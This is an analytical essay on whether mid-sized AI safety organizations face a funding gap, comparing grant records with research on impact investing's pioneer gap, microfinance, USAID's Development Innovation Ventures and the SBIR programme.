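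Some sources of mid-sized grants are disappearing. The Frontier Model Forum gave 11 recipients more than $5 million in total in one round of its AI Safety Fund, an average of roughly half a million dollars each, but Manifund reports that the fund now appears to be winding down. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced a plan for $20 million a year in AI safety funding but has since removed it from its website.

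In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders that offers funding in three bands: $200,000 to $2 million, $2 million to $20 million, and $20 million to more than $200 million. Coefficient labels the lowest band "pre-seed", though it covers most of what a mid-stage organization needs in a year. Project Tailwind is for starting new organizations, so a team of five that has already spent its first small grants might get less help from it than a founder with the same idea and no organization yet.

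Companies have more options. Halcyon invests up to $5 million in them, and sometimes much more, and BlueDot can give seed grants to companies in some cases. Coefficient also invests in companies working on AI and biosecurity. By default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it has no financial stake in firms its policy grants might affect.

### From a first grant to $1 million

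Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, reached $1 million without a series of small grants. It launched with eight people in May 2023, and the next month Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for its start-up costs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had committed about $500,000 more by the time Apollo answered prospective donors' questions on Manifund's *Apollo Research* page. Apollo said there that it could pay its current team for about a year but could not afford everyone it thought it could usefully hire.

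Manifund's regrantors gave Apollo $335,000 between August and December 2023. Apollo later received $2,178,700 for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. It has since grown to around 40 people and become a company. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors this year.

Timaeus started smaller, with $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. It uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how training shapes AI models. Open Philanthropy later recommended two grants totalling $1,557,000 for its operating expenses, so at least one was for $778,500 or more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $276,000 in 2025. Timaeus then merged with Resolution, whose $160 million grant came less than three years after Timaeus got its first funding.

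Eleos AI grew from an even smaller sum. In October 2023 a regrantor paid the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Without the money, he might have set that work aside to apply for jobs. Long founded Eleos a year later, and it has raised more than $2 million from funders such as Macroscopic and Longview.

Better-known groups still receive mid-sized grants alongside larger ones. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, received $660,000 from Open Philanthropy for research by its winter 2024–25 group. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for MATS. It also recommended $548,000 for METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help, but $428,000 of that was a matching pledge. The fund recommended $1,133,000 for Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models.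 Only $205,000 of that was unconditional, and the rest depended on donations from others.

These histories show that organizations can go from small grants to a seven-figure sum, sometimes quickly, but not how many have tried.

### Survivor bias

Manifund chose Timaeus, Eleos and Apollo as three of six successes to show donors what regranting can achieve. The six received about $740,000 of the $5.2 million that regrantors had given away, by my count from Manifund's published figures alone.

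A programme could publish the same list even if all its other grantees had failed. The list is subject to survivor bias, because successful teams have websites, staff and larger grants that make them easy to find afterwards, while teams that gave up are hard to find.

Halcyon's record has the same problem. Halcyon reports launching 30 organizations and companies that went on to raise a total of $500 million, or about $17 million each on average. But the total would be the same if three of them had raised nearly all of it and 20 had raised nothing.

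A fairer test would follow everyone who received a first small grant in a given period. The Long-Term Future Fund would be a good place to start. It paid 327 grants totalling $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). One could count how many of the recipients had raised $500,000 in a single year by 2026.

Even then, the researchers would have to contact the recipients, because a grant database records only payments. In it, a group that closed for lack of money looks the same as one that finished its project. Timaeus merged, but it might appear to have vanished. Many recipients were individuals who never meant to found an organization. In addition, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

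Trace, Manifund's database of more than 4,900 grants, makes the first step easier, but Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the database's subject labels and that some funders' totals are guesses. The share of small organizations that stall will remain unknown until someone does this work.

### Who says there is a gap

Many of the complaints concern small grants. *Find funding fast*, a post about the public funding directory grantmaking.ai, quotes the directory's organizers as saying that smaller AI safety grants get the least attention from existing funders. EA Funds believes that the Transformative AI Fund, which began with about $1 million, could usefully spend several times as much. Both groups were raising money at the time, but figures for 2025 support their claims. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, while Coefficient's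 giving roughly doubled.

In its first round, in 2026, grantmaking.ai also received far more applications than it could fund. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, but its $1 million paid for only 33, at an average of about $30,000. It funded about 6 percent of applications, while the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37 percent in 2022 and early 2023. The comparison is rough because the two programmes differ and a quick application attracts more weak proposals. BlueDot's rapid growth may also have eased the shortage since the 2026 round.

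The evidence for a gap in the middle is more indirect. Apollo had $2 million in its first months and still said it could not hire as many people as it wanted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn had paid for, in the hope that other donors would fund them. Both suggest that organizations could have used more money, but neither shows that mid-stage organizations were worse off than smaller or larger ones.

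### Research charities and lobbying groups

Some organizations struggle to raise money because of what they do. American tax law limits how much charities can lobby but lets social welfare organizations lobby as much as they like. Lobbying means trying to influence particular legislation. A charity can publish research on the risks of AI or explain a bill without taking sides, but asking legislators to vote for the bill counts against its limit.

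Many charities can choose a lobbying limit based on their spending: 20 percent of the first $500,000, 15 percent of the next $500,000, and smaller shares above that, with lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A charity that spends $1 million a year could spend $175,000 of it on lobbying. If its founders want to lobby much more, they usually set up a separate social welfare organization.

A social welfare organization has fewer possible funders than a charity. Donors can't deduct their gifts to it from their taxable income. A private foundation, the usual legal form for a wealthy family's giving, pays a penalty tax if it earmarks money for lobbying. It may give unrestricted grants to a charity that does some lobbying, but its grants to a social welfare organization must be for charitable purposes, and it has to monitor how the recipient spends them.

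Individual donors have more freedom. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, and $772,000 for its separate Action Fund, which does political advocacy. Caution about politics can also affect groups that a funder can legally support. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy.

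A lobbying group faces these limits whether it needs $100,000 or $10 million. They might hurt most when the group is mid-sized and needs more than a few individual donors can give, but they don't by themselves create a gap at that stage. More mid-sized grants from private foundations would do little to help the group.

### Whether money now exceeds good proposals

Others believe that grantmakers and good opportunities are scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post that invites people to apply for jobs at Coefficient, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years, but argues that too few people can find and vet opportunities or recruit founders to create new ones. Manifund, in its appeal for regranting money, also expects large donations from employees of Anthropic and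 OpenAI, and says there is "a lack of good opportunities" to receive them.

Some good organizations will go unfunded, however much money donors have, if nobody has time to examine them. But if there are too few good organizations, most of those that stay small may have been turned down for good reason. Project Tailwind is some evidence that there are too few, since Coefficient would have less reason to recruit founders if existing organizations could use all its money well.

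The Survival and Flourishing Fund's results suggest the opposite. It planned to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025 and recommended $34 million, and in 2026 it again far exceeded its estimate. A fund short of good proposals would more likely have recommended less than it planned. But donors who have become richer or more worried about AI might also accept proposals they would once have rejected, and the published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

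## Early work that others can copy: the pioneer gap

Impact investors also disagreed about whether money or good proposals were scarce. By 2012, hundreds of new funds wanted to invest in companies that serve poor people, but many complained that they couldn't find enough good companies. Koh and colleagues argued in *From Blueprint to Scale* that good companies were scarce because hardly anyone would pay for the work that makes a company ready for investors.

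The Gates Foundation paid for the report. Acumen, which helped Monitor produce it, invests in companies that earlier grants have helped prepare, so it gains if philanthropists make more such grants. The researchers say they focused on what companies need and did not study what drives investors and grantmakers, although much of their argument is about why investors stay away.

### What happens in the four stages

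In the blueprint stage, the founders decide what they will sell and to whom. They finish with a business plan and usually a working prototype. In the validate stage, they sell the product in trials to find out whether customers want it and will pay enough to cover the costs of the whole business. The trials usually expose problems, so the founders revise the product or the price and try again.

In the prepare stage, the firm launches its product and builds whatever the market lacks. It may have to explain the product to customers, train suppliers and set up distribution to remote villages. In the scale stage, it expands into new areas and cuts its costs, often while competing with firms that have noticed its success.

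Preparation costs more for what Koh and colleagues call "push" products, such as insurance or preventive healthcare, which customers don't ask for, than for "pull" products such as mobile phones, which people already want. Husk's customers had never bought electricity and owned few appliances, so the company invented a simple tariff based on each household's appliances. It couldn't find a cheap enough smart meter, so it designed its own. Measures like these kept power theft below 5 percent, compared with an Indian average of over 30 percent. Monitor's research in India suggests that new firms of this kind take more than a decade to reach a reasonable size.

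### Why investors stay away

In the first two stages, deals are small and returns are too low for the risk. A company that serves poor people rarely succeeds enough to make up for an investor's failed investments. Among 50 such businesses in Africa, Monitor found net operating margins of 10 to 15 percent at best. Acumen's companies had an average after-tax loss of 20 percent, and even the eight most profitable averaged a profit of 6 percent.

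Acumen expected to get back little more than it had invested. Impact investors often talk of returns of 10 to 15 percent a year, according to an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review, and want their money back within five to seven years. Over seven years, a fund must almost double its money to earn 10 percent a year, and get back about 2.7 times its investment to earn 15 percent. According to the same article, ordinary venture capital probably doesn't earn this much. Only a third of the 100 venture funds that the Kauffman Foundation had invested in beat the stock market. Some impact investors may therefore be turning down pioneers in favour of investments that seldom earn the returns they want.

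In the prepare stage, much of the benefit of a firm's work goes to others. If a firm spends a year teaching villagers why they should filter their water, a competitor can then sell them a cheaper filter without paying for a campaign. A well-protected technology or an exclusive licence may keep competitors out, but a firm can rarely protect a business model. Customers and suppliers benefit too. For example, a farmer whom the firm has trained to grow a better crop can sell that crop to other buyers.

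The second reason is a better argument for subsidy than the first. A firm may earn low returns because customers value its product at less than it costs to supply, in which case investors are right to refuse to fund it. But if others receive most of the benefit, the work may be worth doing even though the firm loses money. The two reasons partly overlap, since other firms can learn what to avoid from a failed trial in the validate stage.

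### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $2 million preparing a market for water filters, and the work creates $6 million of value for the company, its customers and its imitators. If the company captures a quarter of that value, it earns $1.5 million, which is $0.5 million less than it spent. Society as a whole gains $4 million after subtracting the cost, but an investor who cares only about profit would not fund the work.

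The company would break even if it captured a third of the value, or if a philanthropist gave it $0.5 million. If the philanthropist paid the full $2 million instead, society would gain no more, but the company would make a profit of $1.5 million and the philanthropist would have that much less for other projects.

Some companies need no grant. If this one could capture half of the value, it would earn $3 million, and investors should be willing to fund the work. If the work created only $1.5 million of value, it would be a waste of money no matter how the company and its imitators split it. A philanthropist rarely knows which case applies, and the company has a reason to exaggerate how much others will gain.

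This argument can explain a gap in the middle as well as a general shortage, because the expensive work that benefits competitors comes between the blueprint and scale stages. A blueprint is cheap, so savings and prizes can often pay for it. By the scale stage, the firm spends most of its money on its own plants and staff, and it can sell what they produce.

### Evidence that early money is short

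Monitor spent 16 months studying 439 promising businesses in nine countries of sub-Saharan Africa. It judged that 32 percent were commercially viable and had the potential to reach significant scale, and that 13 percent were already operating at scale. If the viable group included all the businesses already at scale, about 83 businesses were viable but still small. These are the most likely to have been held back by a pioneer gap, but some may have stayed small because they lacked managers or decent roads, or because they were young.

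Monitor also found that only six of the 84 funds investing in Africa or across several regions offered early-stage capital. This count doesn't account for fund size and leaves out foundations and wealthy individuals, but it fits the researchers' interviews, in which the overwhelming majority of impact investing funds and advisers preferred the later stages.

Acumen moved away from early work. In its first three years, 78 percent of its money went to companies in the blueprint and validate stages, compared with 39 percent in the three years before the report. It had stopped making grants in 2004, and in 2009 it began to finance some deals from a fund that had to return money to its backers. That fund was partly for second and third investments in companies Acumen had already invested in, so some of the shift happened because those companies had grown. But the shift also suggests that even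 an investor with a social mission takes fewer early risks when its backers want their money back.

More recent figures come from the Global Impact Investing Network (GIIN), an industry body that surveys impact investors around the world. GIIN's *State of the Market 2025* (2025) divides $218 billion of impact investments by the stage of the company, and reports how 79 investors who also answered the 2019 survey have changed their holdings:

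| Stage of company | Share of investments, 2025 | Yearly change, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed or start-up | 2% | −8% |
| Venture | 10% | +21% |
| Growth | 25% | +21% |
| Mature, private | 28% | +27% |
| Mature, listed on a stock exchange | 18% | +51% |

Young companies need small sums, so the 2 percent is less alarming than it looks. It still comes to more than $4 billion of the $218 billion, and over a third of the investors had invested in companies at this stage.

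It is more worrying that the 79 investors' seed holdings have fallen since 2019, from $894 million to $537 million. *Global volume of capital invested in impact deals in 2024 falls* (Pioneers Post, 2025) quotes GIIN's researchers, who suggest that investors may be avoiding uncertainty. However, some of the start-ups of 2019 may have grown into the venture category, where holdings tripled. Seed and venture holdings together grew about two and a half times, still more slowly than holdings at any later stage.

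These figures are also a poor measure of the pioneer gap, because 70 percent of the money was in high-income regions and many of the companies don't serve poor customers. Investors headquartered in Africa had three-quarters of their money in venture-stage companies, but they made up only 5 percent of the sample, so one large investor could account for much of that share. The survey also covers only a small part of the market, which *State and Size of the Impact Investing Market 2026* (Walsh, Altshuler and colleagues, 2026) estimates at $1.76 trillion, about eight times the amount in the table.

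Other accounts of the trend conflict. In *Hardware Pioneers* (2016), Koh, Hegde and Das thought that more of the right kind of capital was starting to reach pioneers. But CFF's *Africa Small Business Finance* (2025) describes the years since 2015 as a "lost" decade for investment in sub-Saharan Africa, especially in small businesses.

### Whether investable firms are simply scarce

Many investors say they have money but can't find enough good companies. In a J.P. Morgan survey of more than 50 impact investors, cited by Koh and colleagues, a shortage of good opportunities ranked second among the obstacles to the industry's growth, after the lack of a record of successful investments. Acumen considered more than 5,000 companies in ten years and invested in 65. Sustainable Finance Initiative's *SFi 2026影響力週最新調查* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 survey of 121 family offices and other asset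 owners, the most common difficulty, for the third year in a row, was still finding good deals with a profitable way to sell later.

Koh and colleagues agree that good companies are scarce but think the pioneer gap is a major cause. But investors would also complain of a shortage of good companies if it were simply very hard to serve poor people at a profit. Two-thirds of Monitor's 439 businesses were not viable or had little potential to grow. Some may have needed only one more round of trials, and others may have been bad ideas.

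One could test whether early grants help firms attract investors by funding early work at some firms but not others, then comparing how many in each group find investors. The fact that 67 of Acumen's 71 companies had early grants is much weaker evidence, because it leaves out companies that received grants and never found an investor. Manifund's list of successes has the same survivorship bias.

McKenzie's experiment in Nigeria had a comparison group, and few of the winners later sold shares. But the competition was not limited to new business models, so its results may understate how much early grants help a pioneer attract investors. Koh and colleagues plausibly explain why some good companies never appear, but they can't tell from their data how many more there would be if philanthropists paid for the early stages.

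### Microfinance and its imitators

Koh and colleagues' main historical example is microfinance, very small loans to poor people. Grameen Bank in Bangladesh lent to groups whose members shared responsibility for repayment, and sent its agents to the villages. The model was unprofitable for many years, and grants, cheap loans and guarantees kept the early lenders going while they improved it. Investors later put billions of dollars into microfinance lenders.

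The sector received an estimated $20 billion in such subsidies over its first two decades. This figure covers all subsidies to the sector, including any to lenders who were copying the model, so it is not the cost of developing the model.

Later lenders broke even much faster:

| Lender | Founded | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Grameen Bank | 1976 | 17 |
| SKS | 1996 or 1998 | 6 |
| Ujjivan | 2005 | 4 |
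| Equitas | 2007 | 1 |

Koh and colleagues conclude that the subsidies to Grameen helped to establish the model for later lenders. Their comparison of break-even times exaggerates the improvement, because Grameen began in 1976 as a project run by the economist Muhammad Yunus and did not become a bank until 1983. Counting from 1983, it took ten years to break even. The report also gives two founding dates for SKS, one in the text and one in the chart. It lists only four lenders, all of which succeeded, and leaves out any imitators that closed before breaking even.

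The later three also worked in India, where wages, laws and customers differed from those in Bangladesh. By 2007 computers and phones were far cheaper than in 1976, which would have helped a new lender even if Grameen had never existed. New lenders could also hire people with microfinance experience and raise money from investors who had seen it work. These spillovers from the pioneers probably explain part of the fall from ten years to one.

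Even so, microfinance is a better example of the first reason investors stay away, the long wait to break even, than of the second, competition from copiers. The three Indian lenders copied Grameen's methods but didn't compete for its customers in Bangladesh, so an investor in 1976 would have had little reason to worry about them. Waiting until 1993 for the business to break even would have been a good reason to worry.

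### Grants as the remedy

Philanthropists who fund a firm because they want more people to have clean water or electricity should be pleased when competitors copy it, because more people are then served, often at a lower price. Koh and colleagues therefore propose "enterprise philanthropy", which gives a pioneer grants and practical help until investors will take over.

Such grants are unusual. The Shell Foundation paid Husk to develop meters and train workers. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, most grantmakers would be uncomfortable paying for work with no direct effect on villagers' lives. Some of the grants the researchers studied failed, often because the grantmaker, investors and company wanted different things, or because the company never became profitable.

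Better evidence on early grants comes from Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a programme that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched in 2010. It gave grants to researchers, social enterprises and others with new approaches to development (Cheney, 2023, *How USAID's Development Innovation Ventures plans to spend $45M*). USAID (2022) reports that DIV received 11,762 applications and made 252 awards worth $172 million in 47 countries. That is about one award for every 47 applications.

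The economist Michael Kremer, who co-founded DIV, evaluated its early grants with three colleagues. Duflo and Kremer (2023) summarize the results for the 41 innovations DIV funded in its first two years, which included water-treatment dispensers, affordable reading glasses and software for community health workers. They estimate that each dollar invested produced at least $17 in social benefits, a return of over 143 percent a year. DIV's initial target was 15 percent.

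The method doesn't require measuring every project. Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023), which applies it to a different portfolio, explains that it adds up the benefits of the innovations that have matured fastest and compares them with the cost of the whole portfolio, including the failures. Suppose a fund spends $10 million on 40 projects and measures only three, which produce benefits of $100 million, $50 million and $20 million. The fund has produced at least $17 of benefits per dollar spent, even if the other 37 projects achieved nothing, as long as they did no harm.

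This gives a minimum value for the innovations, but not necessarily for the grants. If the glasses would have reached just as many people with another funder's money, DIV deserves less of the credit. Comparing applicants just above and just below DIV's cutoff would help settle this. The result also depends on which benefits are counted. The Center for Global Development reports that the team first estimated $5 of benefits per dollar, then $17 after updating its estimates and including more kinds of benefit.

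Kremer is not neutral either. In slides published by the International Economic Association (2023), he discloses that he is DIV's scientific director and helped develop some of the innovations. Another evaluator, Sasha Gallant, ran the programme. The estimate may still be right, and even if it were several times too high, the programme would not be a bad investment. But it applies only to the first two years, and USAID printed it beside totals for more than a decade of awards.

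Kremer and Thomas also note in *Which Development Innovations Scale?* that a few great successes account for most of the benefits. If four of 40 projects are great successes, a smaller funder that picks five at random will miss all four about 57 percent of the time. Its programme would then look like a failure even though it had followed the same strategy as DIV.

DIV ended when the Trump administration closed USAID in 2025. In February 2026 some of its former leaders relaunched it as a nonprofit, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from two private donors, according to Fortune (2026). The anchor donor is Coefficient Giving. Devex reports that $20 million of this will go to 24 innovations that lost their USAID funding and that the fund will spend the other $28 million over four years. That comes to $7 million a year, compared with its goal of $25 million. The fund offers up to $500,000 to test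 an innovation and up to $1.5 million to scale one that works (DIV Fund, *Test Bright Ideas Scale What Works*).

### Copying in AI safety

A nonprofit earns nothing when AI developers adopt a test it has published. But its funders paid for the test because they wanted developers to use it, so copying is a reason to give the nonprofit more money. Donors also don't expect a financial return, so low returns should not deter them. The pioneer gap argument therefore gives little reason to expect AI safety nonprofits to stall after their first grants.

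A developer may use a published test internally and never mention it, which leaves the nonprofit with little to show its next funder. The funder could ask developers which outside methods they use, and this would cost far less than a new grant programme. Donors may also hold back in the hope that others will pay, as Hansmann argues, but they can do this at any stage, and it is less of a problem when one funder supplies most of the money, as Coefficient does.

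Companies are more vulnerable. Suppose a company spends $2 million developing a way to tell whether an AI model is hiding its abilities, and publishes the method so that others can check it. AI developers can then build the test themselves, and rival companies can sell it. As with the water filters, the public could easily benefit a great deal while the investor loses money. The same could happen if a company persuades hospitals to demand independent tests of the AI systems they buy, because its rivals can sell to those hospitals too.

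Investors' other reason for avoiding pioneers, low returns for the risk, applies less to these companies. Their customers are AI developers and large businesses, which can pay far more than villagers in Bihar, and a software company can grow quickly if its product works. Investors have put roughly $20 million into Apollo, so some are willing to back an evaluation company, though this doesn't show how many others they have turned down.

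A company can also protect itself by keeping its code and test questions private, selling software that is easier to use than a published method, or building a reputation that rivals can't copy. Some secrecy also makes the tests more reliable, since a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass. Investors have good reason to prefer companies that protect themselves in these ways. As a result, safety companies may get plenty of money, but too little for the parts of their work that everyone could use, such as open methods and common standards. A secret method also protects fewer people if developers who don't buy it leave their models untested.

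Grants could pay for this shared work, either at a nonprofit or at a company that agrees to publish the results. A philanthropist could also invest in the company and accept a lower return in exchange for publication. Funders should first check whether the company would have done and published the work anyway, since some companies publish their methods to attract customers and staff.

This explanation is inferred from firms whose customers are very different from those of AI safety companies. Investors may turn down AI safety companies for simpler reasons, such as having few buyers. One could test the explanation by asking investors whether they would have backed the companies they rejected if nobody else could have used those companies' methods. If most would still have refused, grants for shared work would do little to attract investors to those companies, even if the work itself was worth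 funding.

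## Unproven technology: the valley of death and the SBIR evidence

Investors may also turn a company down because nobody yet knows whether its technology works. Suppose a university chemist uses a research grant to show that a new battery material holds its charge in the laboratory. An investor wants to know whether it still works after a thousand charges in a full-sized cell, and testing this would cost $150,000. The research agency won't fund the test because it considers it product development, the investor won't pay until the result is known, and a bank won't lend against an unproven material. The project could stop there even if the material is excellent and a patent would keep competitors from copying it.

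Third Way's *Rescue, Rebuild, and Reinvest* describes this problem in American clean energy. The federal government spends about $8 billion on energy innovation, mostly at universities and national laboratories, and capital markets put about $66 billion into mature clean technologies. There is money on both sides of the valley, but these figures don't establish how much a well-run market would invest in the stage between.

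### A valley or a sea

Ehlers's image of a valley suggests building a bridge, while Branscomb and Auerswald's "Darwinian Sea" suggests more caution. If most ideas fail because they are bad or because a better idea beat them, then public money spent on helping ideas through this stage will mainly keep bad ones alive.

The battery example suggests an answer to Ford and colleagues, who argued that risk alone can't explain a shortage at one stage. The chemist lacks one piece of information that costs little compared with a factory but is worth a great deal to the next funder. If such cases are common, a small grant for testing should greatly improve a firm's chance of finding an investor, but it should make little difference if the sea is a better image. The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) provides the best evidence on which is right.

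### How SBIR works

Congress created SBIR in 1982. Federal agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must reserve 3.2 percent of that money for small firms, and 11 agencies now do so. They committed $4.4 billion in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A firm first applies for a Phase 1 award, which pays for about nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. At the Energy Department, this award rose from $50,000 in 1983 to $150,000 by 2013. Winners can then apply for Phase 2, which in 2013 paid up to $1 million over two years for larger demonstrations. Phase 3 is commercialization, which SBIR money generally doesn't cover. The Defense Department often buys the finished technology, but the Energy Department does not.

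The government takes no shares in the firm in exchange for the money, but founders and investors told the economist Sabrina Howell that applying and reporting were onerous. An application can occupy one or two employees full time for two months.

The programme's legal authority lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress renewed it until September 2031 in a law that President Trump signed on April 13, 2026. From the 2027 fiscal year, agencies must limit how many proposals one firm can submit. The law also creates "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million, meant to turn prototypes into products. To qualify, a firm must already have won a Phase 2 award and show through market research that its technology is effective. It must also match the award dollar for dollar with new private capital or federal money from outside SBIR and its sister programme, which funds joint work with research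 institutions.

These awards may be rare. According to the Congressional Research Service, only agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on SBIR can make them, and they can use up to 0.5 percent of their SBIR funds to do so. In 2022, 0.5 percent of the whole programme's spending was $22 million, less than one award of the maximum size.

### What the first award changed

Early studies of SBIR disagreed. Josh Lerner (1999) found that award winners grew more than similar firms, mainly in regions with a lot of venture capital. Scott Wallsten (2000) found that the awards displaced private funding. The National Academies' *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs* explains Wallsten's objection to studies like Lerner's, which is that officials may choose firms that would have grown anyway.

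*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) got around this problem by using confidential rankings from the Energy Department, which Howell gained access to by working there as an unpaid employee. The department runs many small competitions on narrow topics, such as desalinating water with solar power. Outside experts review the applications, and an official ranks them without knowing how many awards the competition will have. A separate office then decides that number.

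A firm ranked second may therefore win in one competition and lose in another for reasons unrelated to its quality. This let Howell use a regression discontinuity, comparing firms on either side of the cutoff. Her main data cover 1995 to 2013 and include 428 competitions, with an average of 11 applicants and 1.7 awards each. She left out firms that had already won an award from the same offices.

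*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier version, gives the results in more detail. A Phase 1 award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 percent to 19 percent. Most of the increase came within two years. The measure includes angel investments and records whether a firm raised money, but not how much.

The effect was larger for firms that one would expect to have more trouble raising money:

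| Applicants | Increase in the chance of venture capital |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 years old | 16.8 points |
| Older than 3 years | 9.2 points |
| Less than 10 years old | 13.6 points |
| 10 years or older | 4.7 points |
| Newer technologies, such as solar and wind | 18.1 points |
| Established technologies, such as oil and coal | 7.2 points |

The awards also helped more when venture capital was scarce across the country, which fits the idea that good firms were short of money. But they also helped more in cities with a lot of venture capital. Howell calls this a puzzle and suggests that competition for investors may be fiercer in those cities.

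The comparison is convincing because winners and losers near the cutoff had similar ages, locations, patents and earlier investment. But officials knew things about the firms that Howell could not see, and in a competition with 11 applicants, firms with neighbouring ranks can differ a good deal in quality. Investors might also have diverted money from the losers to the winners. Venture capitalists usually invest close to home, so Howell checked whether the effect was larger when winners and losers came from the same city. It was 11.9 points in the same city and 9.9 in different cities, a difference small enough to be due to chance. She could not test whether the programme increased total investment in clean energy.

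The awards also helped firms grow. Howell (2019) matched applicants to census records in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, and found that winning an award increased a firm's employment by about 19 percent, or roughly seven people at the average firm, and its revenue by 15 percent.

Her estimates for patents vary much more. In 2014 she found that winners filed about 2.7 times as many patents within three years, but that other inventors did not cite those patents more often. In 2019 she weighted each firm's patents by later citations. By this measure, winners had 2.5 times as many patents in one statistical model, but only about 30 percent more in another, which was based on logarithms. The 2019 report's summary describes the 2.5-fold result as an increase of about 250 percent, but it is an increase of 150 percent.

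The two models probably disagree because a few firms account for most of the citations. The typical applicant had no citations after the award, while the average was 12. The logarithmic model gives less weight to firms with hundreds of citations. The awards probably led to more patents, but a funder shouldn't rely on any particular multiple.

The versions also differ on survival. The 2014 paper found no robust effect and the 2019 report found none on business failure, but NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell summarizes her research, lists survival among the benefits. The estimate for venture capital is steadier, remaining near 9 or 10 percentage points in most of her checks, although some ways of controlling for rank gave much higher figures.

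Even so, about four in five winners never raised venture capital. The award nearly doubled their chance of raising it, but that chance was low to begin with. Both images of the valley are therefore partly true. Many projects went no further even after someone had paid for the test, but some good ones had been held up for lack of that money.

### Whether investors respond to the money or the approval

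An award could attract investors in three ways. Investors may treat it as a sign that experts approve of the technology (certification). The extra cash may let the founders raise less from investors and keep more of the company, which Howell calls a valuation effect. Or the firm may spend the money on tests and show investors the results (prototyping).

Howell uses a simple model to separate them. An investor hears a pitch that suggests a certain quality but knows that pitches are unreliable, so the investor's estimate lies somewhere between the pitch and the quality of the average firm:

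estimate = (1 − α) × average quality + α × quality suggested by the pitch

The weight α is the variance of true quality among firms, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors in pitches. It is close to 1 when pitches are reliable and close to 0 when they are mostly noise.

Suppose average quality is 40 and a founder's pitch suggests 80, but the variance of the pitch's error is three times that of true quality. Then α is 0.25 and the investor's estimate is 50. An investor who funds only firms above 55 would turn this one down. If a prototype confirms the 80 and cuts the error variance to that of true quality, α rises to 0.5 and the estimate to 60, so the investor funds the firm. Certification can instead raise the estimate through the average. If award winners average 50 rather than 40, the estimate without a prototype rises from 50 to 57.5, even though the investor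 has learned nothing new about this firm in particular.

Prototyping can also hurt a start-up. If the pitch suggests a quality of only 20 and a test confirms it, the investor's estimate falls from 35 to 30. Society still benefits, because the investor can put the money elsewhere.

Howell favours the prototyping explanation over the idea that awards signal quality to investors. Apart from a jump at the award cutoff, a firm's chance of raising venture capital hardly varied with the rank officials gave it. This suggests that officials couldn't identify the better firms, so an award shouldn't impress a well-informed investor. Nearly all of the roughly 30 investors Howell interviewed said that it didn't. "SBIRs have no signal value," said Matthew Nordan, then at the venture firm Venrock, though he added that the money could give a company time to do proof-of-concept work.

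She rejects the valuation effect because it would have made the $1 million Phase 2 award attract more investment than the much smaller first award, and it didn't. In an appendix to the published article, Howell reports that the first award raised the chance of venture capital by 8.6 percentage points in 2008 and 2009, when it was $100,000, and by 18 points in 2010 and 2011, when it was $150,000. If the award worked as a seal of approval, the larger cheque should not have roughly doubled its effect. However, the later years followed a financial crisis and a large federal stimulus, which may explain part of the difference.

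Certification remains possible, because investors may trust awards that carry no information, and interviewees may not know what influences their decisions. Rank also predicted later patents among the better losing applicants, so officials may have had some ability to judge. Howell concluded that the grants worked by funding prototypes partly by ruling out other explanations, since neither she nor the department tracked how firms spent the money.

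Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. It won a Phase 1 award in May 2011 to test its generator and mooring lines, and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive credits the tests for the investment and says the award had no value as certification. But Phase 1 work normally takes nine months and the investment came after six, so the investors may have decided before all the results were in.

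Fremeth, Islam and Marcus disagree in *Signaling by early stage startups* (2018). They matched clean-energy companies that won government grants between 2005 and 2011 with similar companies that did not, and found that the winners were more likely to raise venture capital. In their view, investors see a grant as evidence of technical competence. But winners would also be more likely to raise money if the grants helped by funding prototypes, and matching cannot control for differences the researchers did not observe.

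Evidence from Europe gives Howell some support. *The causal effects of R&D grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2024) also used a regression discontinuity. According to a later paper that Howell co-wrote, the study found that grants increased investment and patenting through the money rather than through certification. In Nigeria, too, McKenzie concluded that the money itself was probably what helped firms grow.

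If grants help mainly by paying for prototypes, a funder should pay for the test that the next funder most wants to see. A prize that carries prestige but little money would help less.

### Why the larger award did less

Howell found that Phase 2 had no measurable effect on venture capital, revenue or employment, even though it offers up to $1 million to firms that have already used a small grant and so seems suited to filling a gap in the middle. She did find more patents. In one estimate the award doubled a firm's citation-weighted patents, but the effect shrank and lost statistical significance when she included previous winners.

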